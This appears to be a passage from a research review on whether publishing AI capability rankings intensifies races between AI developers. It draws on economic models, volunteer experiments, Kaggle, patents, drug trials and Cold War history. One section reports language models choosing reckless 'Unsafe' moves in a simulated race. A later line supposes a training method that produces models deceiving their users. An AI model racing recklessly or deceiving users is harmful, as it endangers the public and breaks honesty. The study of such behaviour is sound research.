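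Paying a laggard to stay out of the race has a similar problem. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to race, which gives the leader a reason to keep paying.

Published assessments could help rivals see whether the gap between them is suitable for such a pact, though they are probably not essential. In the main version of the model, both sides are fully informed, but Stafford and Trager found that pacts can still work when one side can't perfectly monitor whether the other is complying.

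A company might also promise to be careful without getting anything in return. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but in larger markets they race even though they expect achieving it to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on which side of the critical size the market is on.

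This model's stated results don't depend on varying what firms know about one another's capabilities, so they can't establish whether publication helps. But in the model, a firm that convincingly commits to investing more in safety and moving more slowly leads its competitors to slow down too. Convincing them is difficult, and outside reports on the firm's precautions could help. A capability score alone would not, because it doesn't show how careful the firm was.

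A promise by one company may also bring little benefit. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all labs collectively, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that bound everyone.

### Watching a rival over time

In the Emery-Xu model, as in the 2013 one, each competitor chooses its precautions only once. Over a longer race, a company can slow down on condition that its rival does too, but it must be able to tell whether the rival has complied. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can adjust their speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If AI capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face a growing risk of disaster. The firms can race, or they can keep their capabilities in step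 with safety, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

Transparency determines whether firms can sustain pacing at intermediate levels of danger. When the danger is low enough, they can't sustain it even if everything is visible, and when it is high enough, they can sustain it even if progress stays hidden for a long time. Each firm keeps to the slower pace because it expects the other to start racing if it cheats. If new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm that cheats has time to build a lead before its rival can respond. If the delay is too long, cheating becomes worthwhile and pacing breaks down. For example, suppose safety research advances at half the speed at which a firm could develop AI, and capabilities stay hidden for six months. A firm that secretly starts racing then gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed development before its rival notices.

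Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR, working inside a company and reporting on its internal models, could shorten the delay. A leaderboard can't, because it covers only released models. If this is the main benefit of transparency, the most useful assessments are those of internal models, which developers have the strongest commercial reasons to keep secret.

Faster information can also do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can stop development but can't restart it, and that learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. If news is slow enough, both firms may keep racing until disaster strikes, because neither expects a stop to be noticed and copied in time. With faster news, each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. When firms have only moderate trust that their rival is rational and would ever stop, speeding up the news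 can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and speeding it up further can restore that equilibrium.

The strongest result in favour of openness concerns know-how. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With illustrative numbers, racing takes 18 months, and a common rule would extend that to 69. If every lab immediately published all its findings about how to improve capabilities, they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, because none could get ahead. Bostrom worried that shared methods would tighten the race, but that does not happen in this model because the sharing is complete. Real companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and a test score reveals hardly any of this know-how, so the result gives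 little support to publishing assessments.

### Is AI development highly decisive?

If the Emery-Xu model is roughly right, the case for publication depends heavily on m, which nobody has measured for AI. Because taking every precaution lowers performance by one point, m determines how often a developer that took none would beat an equally capable rival that took them all. The developer without precautions would win 88% of the time at m = 2 and 99.8% at m = 6, where publication becomes harmful in the plotted case. Publication would therefore do harm in that case only if abandoning safety made victory over an equal rival almost certain.

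AI development has probably not been that decisive so far. Companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, and the leading indexes still rank different models first. Many precautions, such as a few weeks of testing before a release, take too little time to determine who wins. Research also involves luck. *Information Hazards in AI Races* argues that a race is less decisive when researchers must search through many possible approaches and don't know which algorithms will work.

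The same draft argues that a race is more decisive if progress comes mainly from applying more computing power to known methods, because the leader can then expect to stay ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high in the final stages of a race and in well-established fields. In 2023 they could cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, but those forecasts are a poor guide to late 2026, when METR tentatively credits AI assistance with most of the recent acceleration in research at Anthropic.

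If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead can quickly become a large one. In the 18-month race described above, a lab spends about 15 months on the first half of the progress and only three on the second. A competitor following the same path three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished. If complete safety required a six-month delay, as in Bostrom's example, skipping that delay could decide the race. These scenarios are invented, but they show how a race that has involved a lot of luck could become highly decisive near its end.

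A race can have an enormous prize and still depend mostly on luck, so a large prize doesn't show that a race is decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. In the models' terms, a smaller benefit from winning means lower enmity, which reduces the risk at any level of decisiveness but doesn't show that decisiveness (m) is low.

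Developers' beliefs about m also matter, because they guide the choice of precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that competitors who expect rapid, predictable progress probably think the race is decisive, and warn that unfounded hype could make them take needless risks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that fear of coming second makes competitors undervalue waiting. Published assessments may encourage such beliefs. Besides showing who is ahead, a graph of AI abilities rising steeply and steadily may convince developers that a small lead will soon be impossible to overcome. If so, publication would lead them to act as if the race were more decisive.

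On balance, the theory supports publishing ordinary rankings while luck still plays a large part and weak or distant competitors might otherwise overestimate their rivals. The case for publishing them weakens as AI research becomes faster and more predictable, particularly if the leaders are close together. The models of longer races also support reporting on unreleased systems, because companies that want to slow down together need some way to check on one another.

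## Experiments: how people behave in a race they can watch

The models in the last two sections assume that competitors work out their best strategy and follow it. Experiments with volunteers can test whether people do this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the experiment closest to those models. The data did not support the preregistered hypotheses, which were that people would play more safely when recklessness carried a higher risk and that a person's taste for gambling would predict how recklessly they played. The finding in the title came from exploratory analyses run after these null results, so it still needs a proper test.

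### The race game

Pairs of online volunteers played companies in a technological race. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in the short run, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. From the fifth round onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had taken more steps by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

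The winner could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum is 60%, and one player chooses Unsafe three times while the other always chooses Safe. The first player wins by 10.5 steps to nine, but then has a 3/9 × 60% = 20% chance of losing everything. The other player faces no such risk and loses nothing if the winner has a setback, whereas in the theoretical models the winner's disaster harms everyone.

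From the second round on, people played Unsafe 56% of the time both when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%. They did so 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, a condition Fernández Domingos and Han added after the first results surprised them. They also analysed a simplified game with only four possible strategies. In its equilibrium at 90% maximum risk, both players start Safe and then copy each other, so neither ever plays Unsafe. Real players behaved very differently, which is a reason to be wary of the exact percentages in any equilibrium model of an AI race.

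### What came before an Unsafe move

The exploratory analysis used logistic regression on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. After a rival played Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so in the next round were about 1.8 times as high as after the rival played Safe (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607). A player with a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have a 65% chance after an Unsafe one. These figures are for a player who had just played Safe and was roughly level in the race.

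The effect of race position depended on what had just happened. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the coefficient for each step ahead was −0.296, which means that the odds of playing Unsafe fell by about a quarter. For each step behind, they rose by about a third. But the coefficient changes by +0.466 if the player's own last move was Unsafe, which makes the total +0.170. Adding up the published coefficients for all four cases gives the following:

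| Own last move | Rival's last move | Change in the odds of playing Unsafe per step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

So being ahead went with more caution mainly among players who had just had a quiet round, and even for them the evidence is thin. The estimate of −0.296 is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out each player's first move. A step is also large compared with most changes in the gap during a round. If one player chooses Safe and the other Unsafe, the gap changes by only half a step.

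The effect of being ahead is also hard to separate from the habits that put a player there. Unsafe moves are faster, so reckless players tend to lead. In a simpler regression that estimates the effect of position without accounting for what happened in the previous round, leaders if anything played Unsafe slightly more often.

The evidence that players respond to a rival's move is stronger, but the effect may be smaller than it looks. In the registered analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the coefficient fell to 0.282 (odds about 1.3 times as high) and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that all these figures are associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

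Every player could see both players' previous moves, steps, earnings and accumulated risk on the screen. No group played without this information, which is the experiment's main limitation for the question of publication. It can't show whether hiding a rival's progress would make people act more safely or more recklessly.

The best predictor of an Unsafe move was the rival's carelessness, which players could see but a leaderboard doesn't show. If people copy their rivals, publishing developers' precautions could spread caution among careful developers and recklessness among careless ones, whether or not scores are published.

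### Language models in the same game

In August, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models into the same two-player race. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors. Over the first five rounds people played Unsafe 56% of the time, while the seven models ranged from 17% to 83%:

| Player | Unsafe moves, rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
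| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Each model also behaved much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues identified eleven common patterns in 760 individual records of play, though some records fitted none of them. People showed all eleven. GPT-5-nano followed three mostly safe patterns in 95% of its games, and the two Claude models nearly always followed one of two patterns that began with both players choosing Safe.

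Players with similar averages could still react differently. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move from five facts about the game, and measured how much each fact contributed. For people, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the total contribution, though the predictions were only slightly better than chance. For GPT-5.4-nano, whose average was almost the same as people's, it accounted for 7%. For GPT-5-nano, it accounted for 4%, and the gap between the players accounted for 44%. Hiding a rival's progress would probably affect these players differently.

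Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five copies of the same model. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. In these larger races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, leading copies played Unsafe more often than last-placed ones, perhaps because the copies that played Unsafe most often had already moved into the lead.

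Changing the description of the executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, a measured taste for risk was almost unrelated to Unsafe play.

Running the missing experiment on language models would be cheap, but these results suggest that the models would be poor substitutes for people. They may not even follow the game. In a separate check by Pham and colleagues, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. They report the check for this model only, so it doesn't show how well the seven others understood the race. Like the human volunteers, all the models could see their rivals' progress.

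### Does seeing the standings make people try harder?

Economists have run contests in which they controlled what competitors could see. Competitors in these contests made no choices about safety, so the results are evidence only about effort, which in an AI race would correspond to spending and speed.

*Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022) is the best match for the difference between private and public information. In the experiment, 96 Purdue University students competed in pairs. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay $1 for a new "innovation" of random quality, and whoever had the best one at the end won $10. Each student played eight contests knowing only their own results and eight with a leaderboard showing the best score so far. Half the groups started with the leaderboard.

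The leaderboard reduced effort. Pairs bought an average of 8.50 innovations without it and 7.54 with it, a fall of 11%. Hudja and colleagues then ran four-player contests with 172 other students and a $30 prize, and the leaderboard lowered the average by 21%, from 18.83 to 14.93. The effect was larger with four players than with two, but the prize had changed too.

Much of the fall in the two-player contests came from leaders who relaxed once they knew they were ahead. In the sixth round, leaders with a score of 15 or less bought another innovation 42% of the time when they couldn't see the standings and 21% when they could. Followers kept trying more often, but a high leading score discouraged them. In the last round, they bought another innovation 63% of the time when the leading score was 15 or less and 39% when it was higher.

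This is a disadvantage of leaderboards for an organiser who wants the best possible innovation, but it is encouraging for somebody who wants a slower AI race. However, Hudja and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite effect in a long enough contest, because followers have more time to catch up. The AI race has no fixed end date, so a leaderboard might not slow it.

*Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) found that a leaderboard greatly increased effort. Lemus and Marshall divided 220 University of Illinois students into 44 contests of five and randomly gave half the contests a live leaderboard. The students had ten days to solve a simple prediction problem, could submit up to ten answers a day, and competed for a $50 gift card. Contests without a leaderboard received 31.6 fewer submissions on average, which, given the overall average of 23.6, implies about 8 submissions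 without a leaderboard and 39 with one. The best score was also lower without a leaderboard.

Much of this conflict may come from whether students knew their own scores. Hudja and colleagues always told students their scores, but Lemus and Marshall's contests without a leaderboard gave no feedback. Adding a leaderboard therefore showed students how good their own answers were as well as how they compared with others. Somebody who doesn't know whether an answer is any good has little reason to keep improving it. AI developers already know their own scores, so Hudja and colleagues' comparison is closer to the choice evaluators face. The Illinois students also spent time rather than money on each submission, which may have made them more willing to continue.

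Hudja and colleagues describe two other experiments. In a two-stage contest by Ludwig and Lünser, feedback changed when people made an effort but not how much effort they made overall. In a contest by Deck and Kimbrough, where nobody knew whether success was possible, withholding information led to better innovation. News that rivals had not yet succeeded made people more pessimistic, and a published failure might discourage AI developers in the same way.

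### Exact scores, ranks and thresholds

An evaluator can also publish less than the full result. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025) compared four kinds of feedback in an experiment with 180 students in Abu Dhabi. Pairs of students bid in two stages for a prize of 20 dirhams. The higher total bid won, but both players paid what they had bid. After the first stage, they learned the rival's exact bid, who was ahead, whether the rival had bid at least 5, or whether the rival had bid at least 10.

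The type of feedback made no detectable difference to total bids. In all four versions, the two players together spent on average between 7% and 9% more than the prize was worth. Vaguer feedback did not measurably reduce bids, which is relevant to proposals to publish only whether a model has passed a danger threshold. But the experiment can't show whether giving no feedback would have reduced them, because the students played without feedback only in practice rounds, which Goel and colleagues did not include in the comparison.

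Players who were behind gave up more often when they could see that the gap was large. Goel and colleagues estimate that a player who had bid nothing in the first stage had about an 18% chance of bidding nothing again if the rival was level, about 36% if the rival was ahead by a quarter of the prize's value, and about 48% if the rival was ahead by half. People who had already spent more were less likely to quit, even though they couldn't recover the money. An AI company that has spent billions on data centres may be similarly reluctant to withdraw after a bad ranking.

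### Rankings and risk

Some people respond to falling behind by giving up, which is reassuring, but others take more risk, which is worrying. The best evidence for the second response comes from finance. In *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) ran investment experiments with 657 professionals and 432 students. Rankings led professionals who were doing badly to take more risk. Students took more risk only when the experimenters offered tournament incentives.

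People seem to care about rankings even when no money is attached. In an early version of their paper, based on 204 professionals, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016) found that anonymous rankings increased risk-taking and that adding financial incentives did not increase it further. They attributed the effect to a desire for a positive self-image. In *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions*, Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of publicly announcing the winners or losers, with 864 students and 330 professionals. Publicity had little effect on the professionals, because those who were behind were already taking more risk for their own reasons. If AI executives are similar, telling them their rank privately could do much the same harm as publishing it.

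Pay may still affect whether people take more risk when they fall behind. In *Delegated Decision Making and Social Competition in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018), 965 professionals invested on behalf of other people. Those who fell behind took more risk with that money, except when their own pay was flat. The leaders of AI companies don't have flat incentives, since a higher ranking can bring customers and investment.

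These experiments are closer to the worry about AI than the effort contests are, because the participants chose how much risk to accept. But a bad investment hurts the investor or a client, while an AI disaster could hurt the whole world, including the company that caused it. People might be more careful with a risk that large, or they might think about it less because most of the harm would fall on others.

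### The missing experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding transparency to their race in future work. The most direct test would randomly assign pairs to versions in which a rival's progress is visible, hidden or delayed by, say, two rounds. The delayed version would test whether learning of a rival's progress late undermines mutual restraint, as the models of longer races predict. The main outcome would be the chance that the winner causes a disaster, which would have to cost both players their earnings.

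Removing the rival's progress from the screen would not hide it, because players could infer it from their round payments. A player who chooses Safe and earns 0.6 points instead of 1 knows that the rival chose Unsafe. The experimenters would also have to withhold the round payments until the end or make them independent of the rival's move.

In the current visible version, anyone who knows the number of rounds can work out from a rival's steps exactly how often the rival played Unsafe. Developers can't work this out from real scores, so the visible version should also give each player a different secret speed to recreate that uncertainty. A fourth version could show the rival's precautions but not their progress, to separate copying from the urge to catch up.

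Random head starts would deal with the problem that reckless players tend to take the lead. They would also show whether visibility does more harm in close races than in lopsided ones, as the 2013 model predicts. Because professionals and students reacted differently to rankings, at least some players should be people who manage technology projects.

The experiment would need about 400 players in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions. The 2026 analysis had 97 to 136 per group. The experiment would probably need even more players, because the two players in a pair influence each other.

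## Records from other contests: weapons, patents, drugs and prediction prizes

The volunteers in those experiments competed for small prizes over minutes or days. Governments, companies and scientists have raced for much larger ones over years, sometimes openly and sometimes in secret. Their records show how people behave when a great deal is at stake, but are harder to interpret than the experiments because people's reasons for hiding or revealing their progress usually affect the race in other ways too.

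### Four Cold War cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical races, sorted by the size of the gap and by whether the laggard knew how capable the leader was:

| Case | Gap with the leader | What the laggard knew | Risk the laggard took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | Large | Only its own capability | High |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Large | Both sides' capability | Low |
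| Sputnik and the space race | Small | Both sides' capability | High |
| South Africa's nuclear bomb | Small | Only its own capability | Low |

The pattern matches the theory that openness eases competition between rivals that are far apart and intensifies it between rivals that are close. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate the theory, and the details fit it less well than they appear to in the table.

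In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped that the United States would believe it was far behind and give up. But the Soviet Union did not back up the claim, so the Americans had to guess. They assumed the worst and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

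Other records confirm that American officials badly overestimated the Soviet missile force. In late 1957 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 100 intercontinental ballistic missiles by 1960, and the US Air Force expected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. By the end of 1960 the Soviet Union had deployed two. The first American missile had become operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one. A 1961 intelligence estimate sharply reduced the figures but still put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers. It is reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

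The uncertainty helped people who wanted more missiles. Day explains in *Of myths and missiles* that CIA analysts already thought the evidence for large Soviet deployments was poor, but Air Force generals could argue for the worst case until a satellite mission in late 1961 proved them wrong. An AI executive who wants to cut testing short could make a similar argument about a rival's unreleased models.

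It is less clear that this was a race run without information about the rival's capabilities. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* says that the agency's secret estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It attributes the crisis to the Soviet surge in missile development and space flight from the summer of 1957, and to public comparisons of estimated Soviet missiles with planned American ones. The CIA had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but the Soviet Union had shown what its rockets could do by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in the same month as Khrushchev's boast. The first and third cases in the table therefore partly reflect the same American reaction.

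The missile race also doesn't fit the model well. American officials who believed the Air Force's figures thought they knew the size of the gap and that it was large, and in the model a laggard who believes this usually gives up. Most of the buildup also came after the United States had learned that it wasn't behind, as it went from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 in 1965. It may have planned some of these while it still feared a gap, but ignorance of Soviet numbers can't explain why it kept building for another four years.

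Emery-Xu and colleagues read Sputnik as the opposite case, in which openness started a race. Each side already knew that the other had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower underestimated Soviet progress and did not make speed a priority until after Sputnik. An American launch failed in December 1957, and another succeeded in January 1958. This is reasonable evidence that a public demonstration can speed up a rival, but besides revealing a gap, Sputnik proved that a satellite could reach orbit and embarrassed the United States in front of the world. The case also shows little about how much risk competitors will accept, because a failed satellite launch does not endanger the rest of the world.

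South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, all in secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this secrecy prevented a race, because rivals did not know how far behind they were. They may be right, but South Africa's neighbours had little prospect of building a bomb whatever they knew, and its six weapons did not bring it close to the superpowers. Secrecy also protected the programme from governments that would have tried to stop it. The United States was suspicious enough to block exports of nuclear fuel, but other countries did little because they didn't realise how far the work had gone. If AI developers kept their results secret, they might avoid provoking rivals, but governments would also struggle to tell how capable their systems were.

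The last case is the treaty under which most countries have agreed not to build nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil could probably build them but have chosen not to. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race would be futile because everyone can see how far ahead the nuclear powers are. But treaty members also receive civilian nuclear technology, and a country that tried to build a bomb would risk retaliation. Either could be reason enough not to try, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of knowing how far ahead the leaders are. North Korea knew this too and raced anyway, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to high enmity.

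### Racing against an imagined rival

Not knowing a feared rival's progress is most wasteful when that rival is barely in the race. During the Second World War, scientists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, feared that Germany would get there first. One of them, Edward Teller, also feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that ignition was improbable, but some remained worried until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the government chose to move quickly partly because it did not know how far Germany had got.

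Germany never came close to a bomb. Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein in 1947 as saying that he would have done nothing to help the project if he had known that the Germans would fail. Better information in 1940 would probably have weakened the case for starting. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test still went ahead in July. As with the missiles, the truth came too late to stop a programme that by then had money, staff and other purposes. If AI companies behave similarly, reassuring news about a rival will do more good before they commit to a large project than after.

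Evidence that an atomic bomb was feasible pushed the American project forward. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 scientists had narrowed the range enough to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and by 1944 the project was using 0.4% of American GDP. The United States had also entered the war by then, which would have raised spending anyway. But the sequence supports the worry that evidence of feasibility attracts money, even when it contains no news about rivals.

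The Soviet biological weapons programme operated in closed cities that most maps left out. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that its scientists, like those of the Manhattan Project, cited the danger of a rival catching up as a reason to put performance before safety. The rival they feared was the United States, although it had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Anthrax escaped from one of the programme's laboratories, in Sverdlovsk, and killed people who lived nearby.

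Of the historical cases, Sverdlovsk most resembles the worry about frontier AI, because the victims had no part in the race. Secrecy kept Soviet scientists from seeing that the United States had stopped, and it kept the people of Sverdlovsk from seeing what was being made next to them. Publishing AI capabilities could in principle help with both problems, but only if developers believed what their rivals published, and Soviet scientists had little reason to believe American announcements.

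### Leaderboards: strong teams push, weak teams quit

Studies with thousands of observations can separate the effects of information from other causes better than a few Cold War accounts can. Besides the trial with students, Lemus and Marshall studied 57 contests on Kaggle, a website where companies and agencies offer prizes for the most accurate predictions. The average contest had 894 teams and a prize of about $30,000.

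Every contest had a public leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall could not compare contests with and without one. Instead, they used submission records to estimate how able the teams were and how much effort each attempt took. Then they simulated the same contests with each team seeing only its own scores. They found that a leaderboard increased the number of submissions by about 21% and the best score by 1.7%.

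In the simulation, unlike in the student trial, teams can see their own scores even without a leaderboard. The Kaggle result therefore suggests that rankings alone can increase effort, whereas Hudja and colleagues found that a leaderboard reduced effort in laboratory contests. But nobody observed a Kaggle contest without a leaderboard, so the result depends on how accurate the model is.

The observed behaviour was more mixed. When somebody raised the top score substantially, the total number of submissions fell by about 2%. Teams that went on to finish in the top ten submitted about 5% more, while the rest submitted about 4% less. Part of this difference arises because teams that keep trying are more likely to end up in the top ten. Even so, it agrees with the simulation, in which the extra submissions came mainly from the strongest teams.

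The leading AI developers are more like the top ten teams than the hundreds below. A leaderboard might therefore persuade weaker companies to leave the race while making the leaders push harder, and the leaders are the most likely to build dangerous systems. As in the laboratory contests, the number of submissions measures only spending and speed. In most of the contests, the estimated total cost of the submissions exceeded the prize.

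The effect varied a good deal, and in about a fifth of the contests the simulated leaderboard lowered the best score. The leaderboard added more effort when a new attempt was expensive relative to the prize, and when strong teams' scores varied widely, which made the lead change more often. AI developers have often overtaken one another, which suggests that a leaderboard would add effort. Nobody knows the size of the prize in AI development, so it can't be compared with the cost of an attempt.

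A Kaggle team without a leaderboard would have almost no way to see how others were doing. AI developers have other ways to follow their rivals, so closing the AI leaderboards would probably change behaviour less. A bad prediction also harmed only the team that submitted it, so the study gives no direct evidence on how much effort developers put into safety or how much risk they accept.

### Patents: publishing the method

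A change in American patent law provides a cleaner comparison. The US patent office used to keep an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. It then began publishing applications after 18 months, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Opponents, including 26 Nobel laureates who wrote to the Senate, had warned that early publication would stifle invention.

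*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compared 316,563 American applications filed between 1998 and 2003 with "twin" applications for the same inventions in Europe. The European office had long published applications after 18 months, so the new American rule changed the timing only for the American twins. After the change, inventors used one another's work more, and later patents cited the American twins sooner and 14.7% more often over ten years.

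Publication redirected research as well as encouraging it. Patents that had been very similar became less so, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that companies stopped duplicating work once they could see that somebody else was doing it. More distant inventions became more alike, as companies borrowed ideas from less closely related work.

The rule may also have increased research spending. It brought publication forward by more for firms in fields where patents had taken longer to be granted. Hegde and colleagues found, in the version published in 2023, that listed firms whose delay had been one standard deviation longer raised their research spending by 4%. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of twins, because firms in slow fields may have differed in other ways. If the finding is right, publication did not discourage research, as the laureates had feared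 it would, but that is less reassuring to anyone who wants a slower race.

The rule also made it easier for companies to license inventions from each other. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* studied licensing in the biomedical industry and attributed a reduction of about ten months in licensing delays to the rule. A company that learns of a rival's invention early can pay to use it instead of racing to invent its own version.

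Capability assessments are unlikely to have the same benefits. A patent describes how an invention works and gives its owner legal protection, including a claim to royalties for use between publication and grant. Rivals can learn almost nothing about a developer's methods from a hacking score, so publishing one can't save them much duplicated work, and it gives the developer nothing to license. The patent study is better evidence about publishing algorithms than about publishing capability assessments. It also doesn't show whether publication made companies less careful, because Hegde and colleagues measured citations, patents and spending, but not how much companies tested their inventions.

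Companies could keep an American patent application secret until it was granted if they gave up protection abroad. Publication had its largest effects in fields where many applicants chose secrecy. The information that companies most want to hide may therefore be the information that changes rivals' behaviour most, which is a problem for any voluntary system of AI disclosure.

### Drugs: news that a rival has failed

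Leaderboards and patents mostly record successes. Companies have less reason to disclose failures. Akcigit and Liu (2013) point out in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* that a firm that has reached a dead end benefits when its competitors waste money on the same approach. Drug development is an exception, because investors, regulators and trial registries make most failures public.

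In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 drug projects, each consisting of one drug aimed at one disease, that were in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger looked at what companies did with their own projects in the six months after a competitor dropped one, and compared this with what happened to similar projects when there was no such news.

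| The failed project shared | Change in the rate at which companies ended their own project |
|---|---|
| Disease and biological mechanism | More than doubled |
| Mechanism only | Up by about 17% |
| Disease only | No detectable change |

A company normally ended about 1.2% of its projects each quarter, so even a doubled rate left most of them running. But Krieger estimates that companies would otherwise have run 3.7% more quarters of phase II trials, at a cost of more than two billion dollars.

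In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism and gave epacadostat's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers stopped three trials of another such drug, which it had acquired in a deal worth $1.25 billion.

Two similar drugs might also fail at about the same time because they share a flaw, without either company learning from the other. Krieger found no rise in terminations during the nine months before a competitor's announcement, which makes this explanation less likely. But where few companies were working on a disease, they were less likely to drop a drug after a rival drug with a different mechanism failed, presumably because they saw a better chance of dominating the market.

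The study measures whether companies kept spending on a project. Since many drugs fail because they are unsafe, it also comes close to measuring how much risk companies accept. Its findings suggest that AI evaluators should publish failures as well as scores. If a tester found that a popular training method produced models that deceived their users, other developers might drop the method before spending much on it.

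A drug that fails its trials, however, is worth very little because regulators won't approve it, so the company has a commercial reason to stop. An AI developer may lack that reason, because a model that fails a safety test may still be extremely useful to customers. A rival that reads about the failure may therefore conclude that the model is worth copying. Independent boards can also stop a drug trial, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model. Patients in drug trials have agreed to take part, unlike the people an AI model might harm.

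### Structural biology: speed and care

The closest thing to a measurement of safety effort comes from scientists who work out the shapes of proteins. They race to publish first, usually without seeing one another's progress. A team that loses receives 21% fewer citations, according to *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025). That penalty is much milder than in the models of AI races, where the winner takes everything.

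In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used a public database that scores protein structures on their precision and fit to the experimental data. They measured how promising each structure was by predicting its citations from features known in advance, such as the organism it came from. Scientists finished the most promising structures more than two months faster than the least promising ones, but the most promising structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

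Promising proteins might simply be harder to work out, so Hill and Stein used a comparison group of government-funded scientists. These scientists' job was to add a wide range of structures to the database, and they cared less about publishing first. Quality fell less steeply in this group as proteins became more promising. The difference between the groups suggests that competition made work on the most promising proteins over four months faster and 0.4 standard deviations lower in quality. The comparison group may have felt some competition too, which would make the true effect larger.

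Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told half that another team was almost certainly working on something very similar, and the other half that almost certainly nobody was. Those told they had a competitor expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions. Replies from 8,237 researchers in a range of fields showed broadly similar effects.

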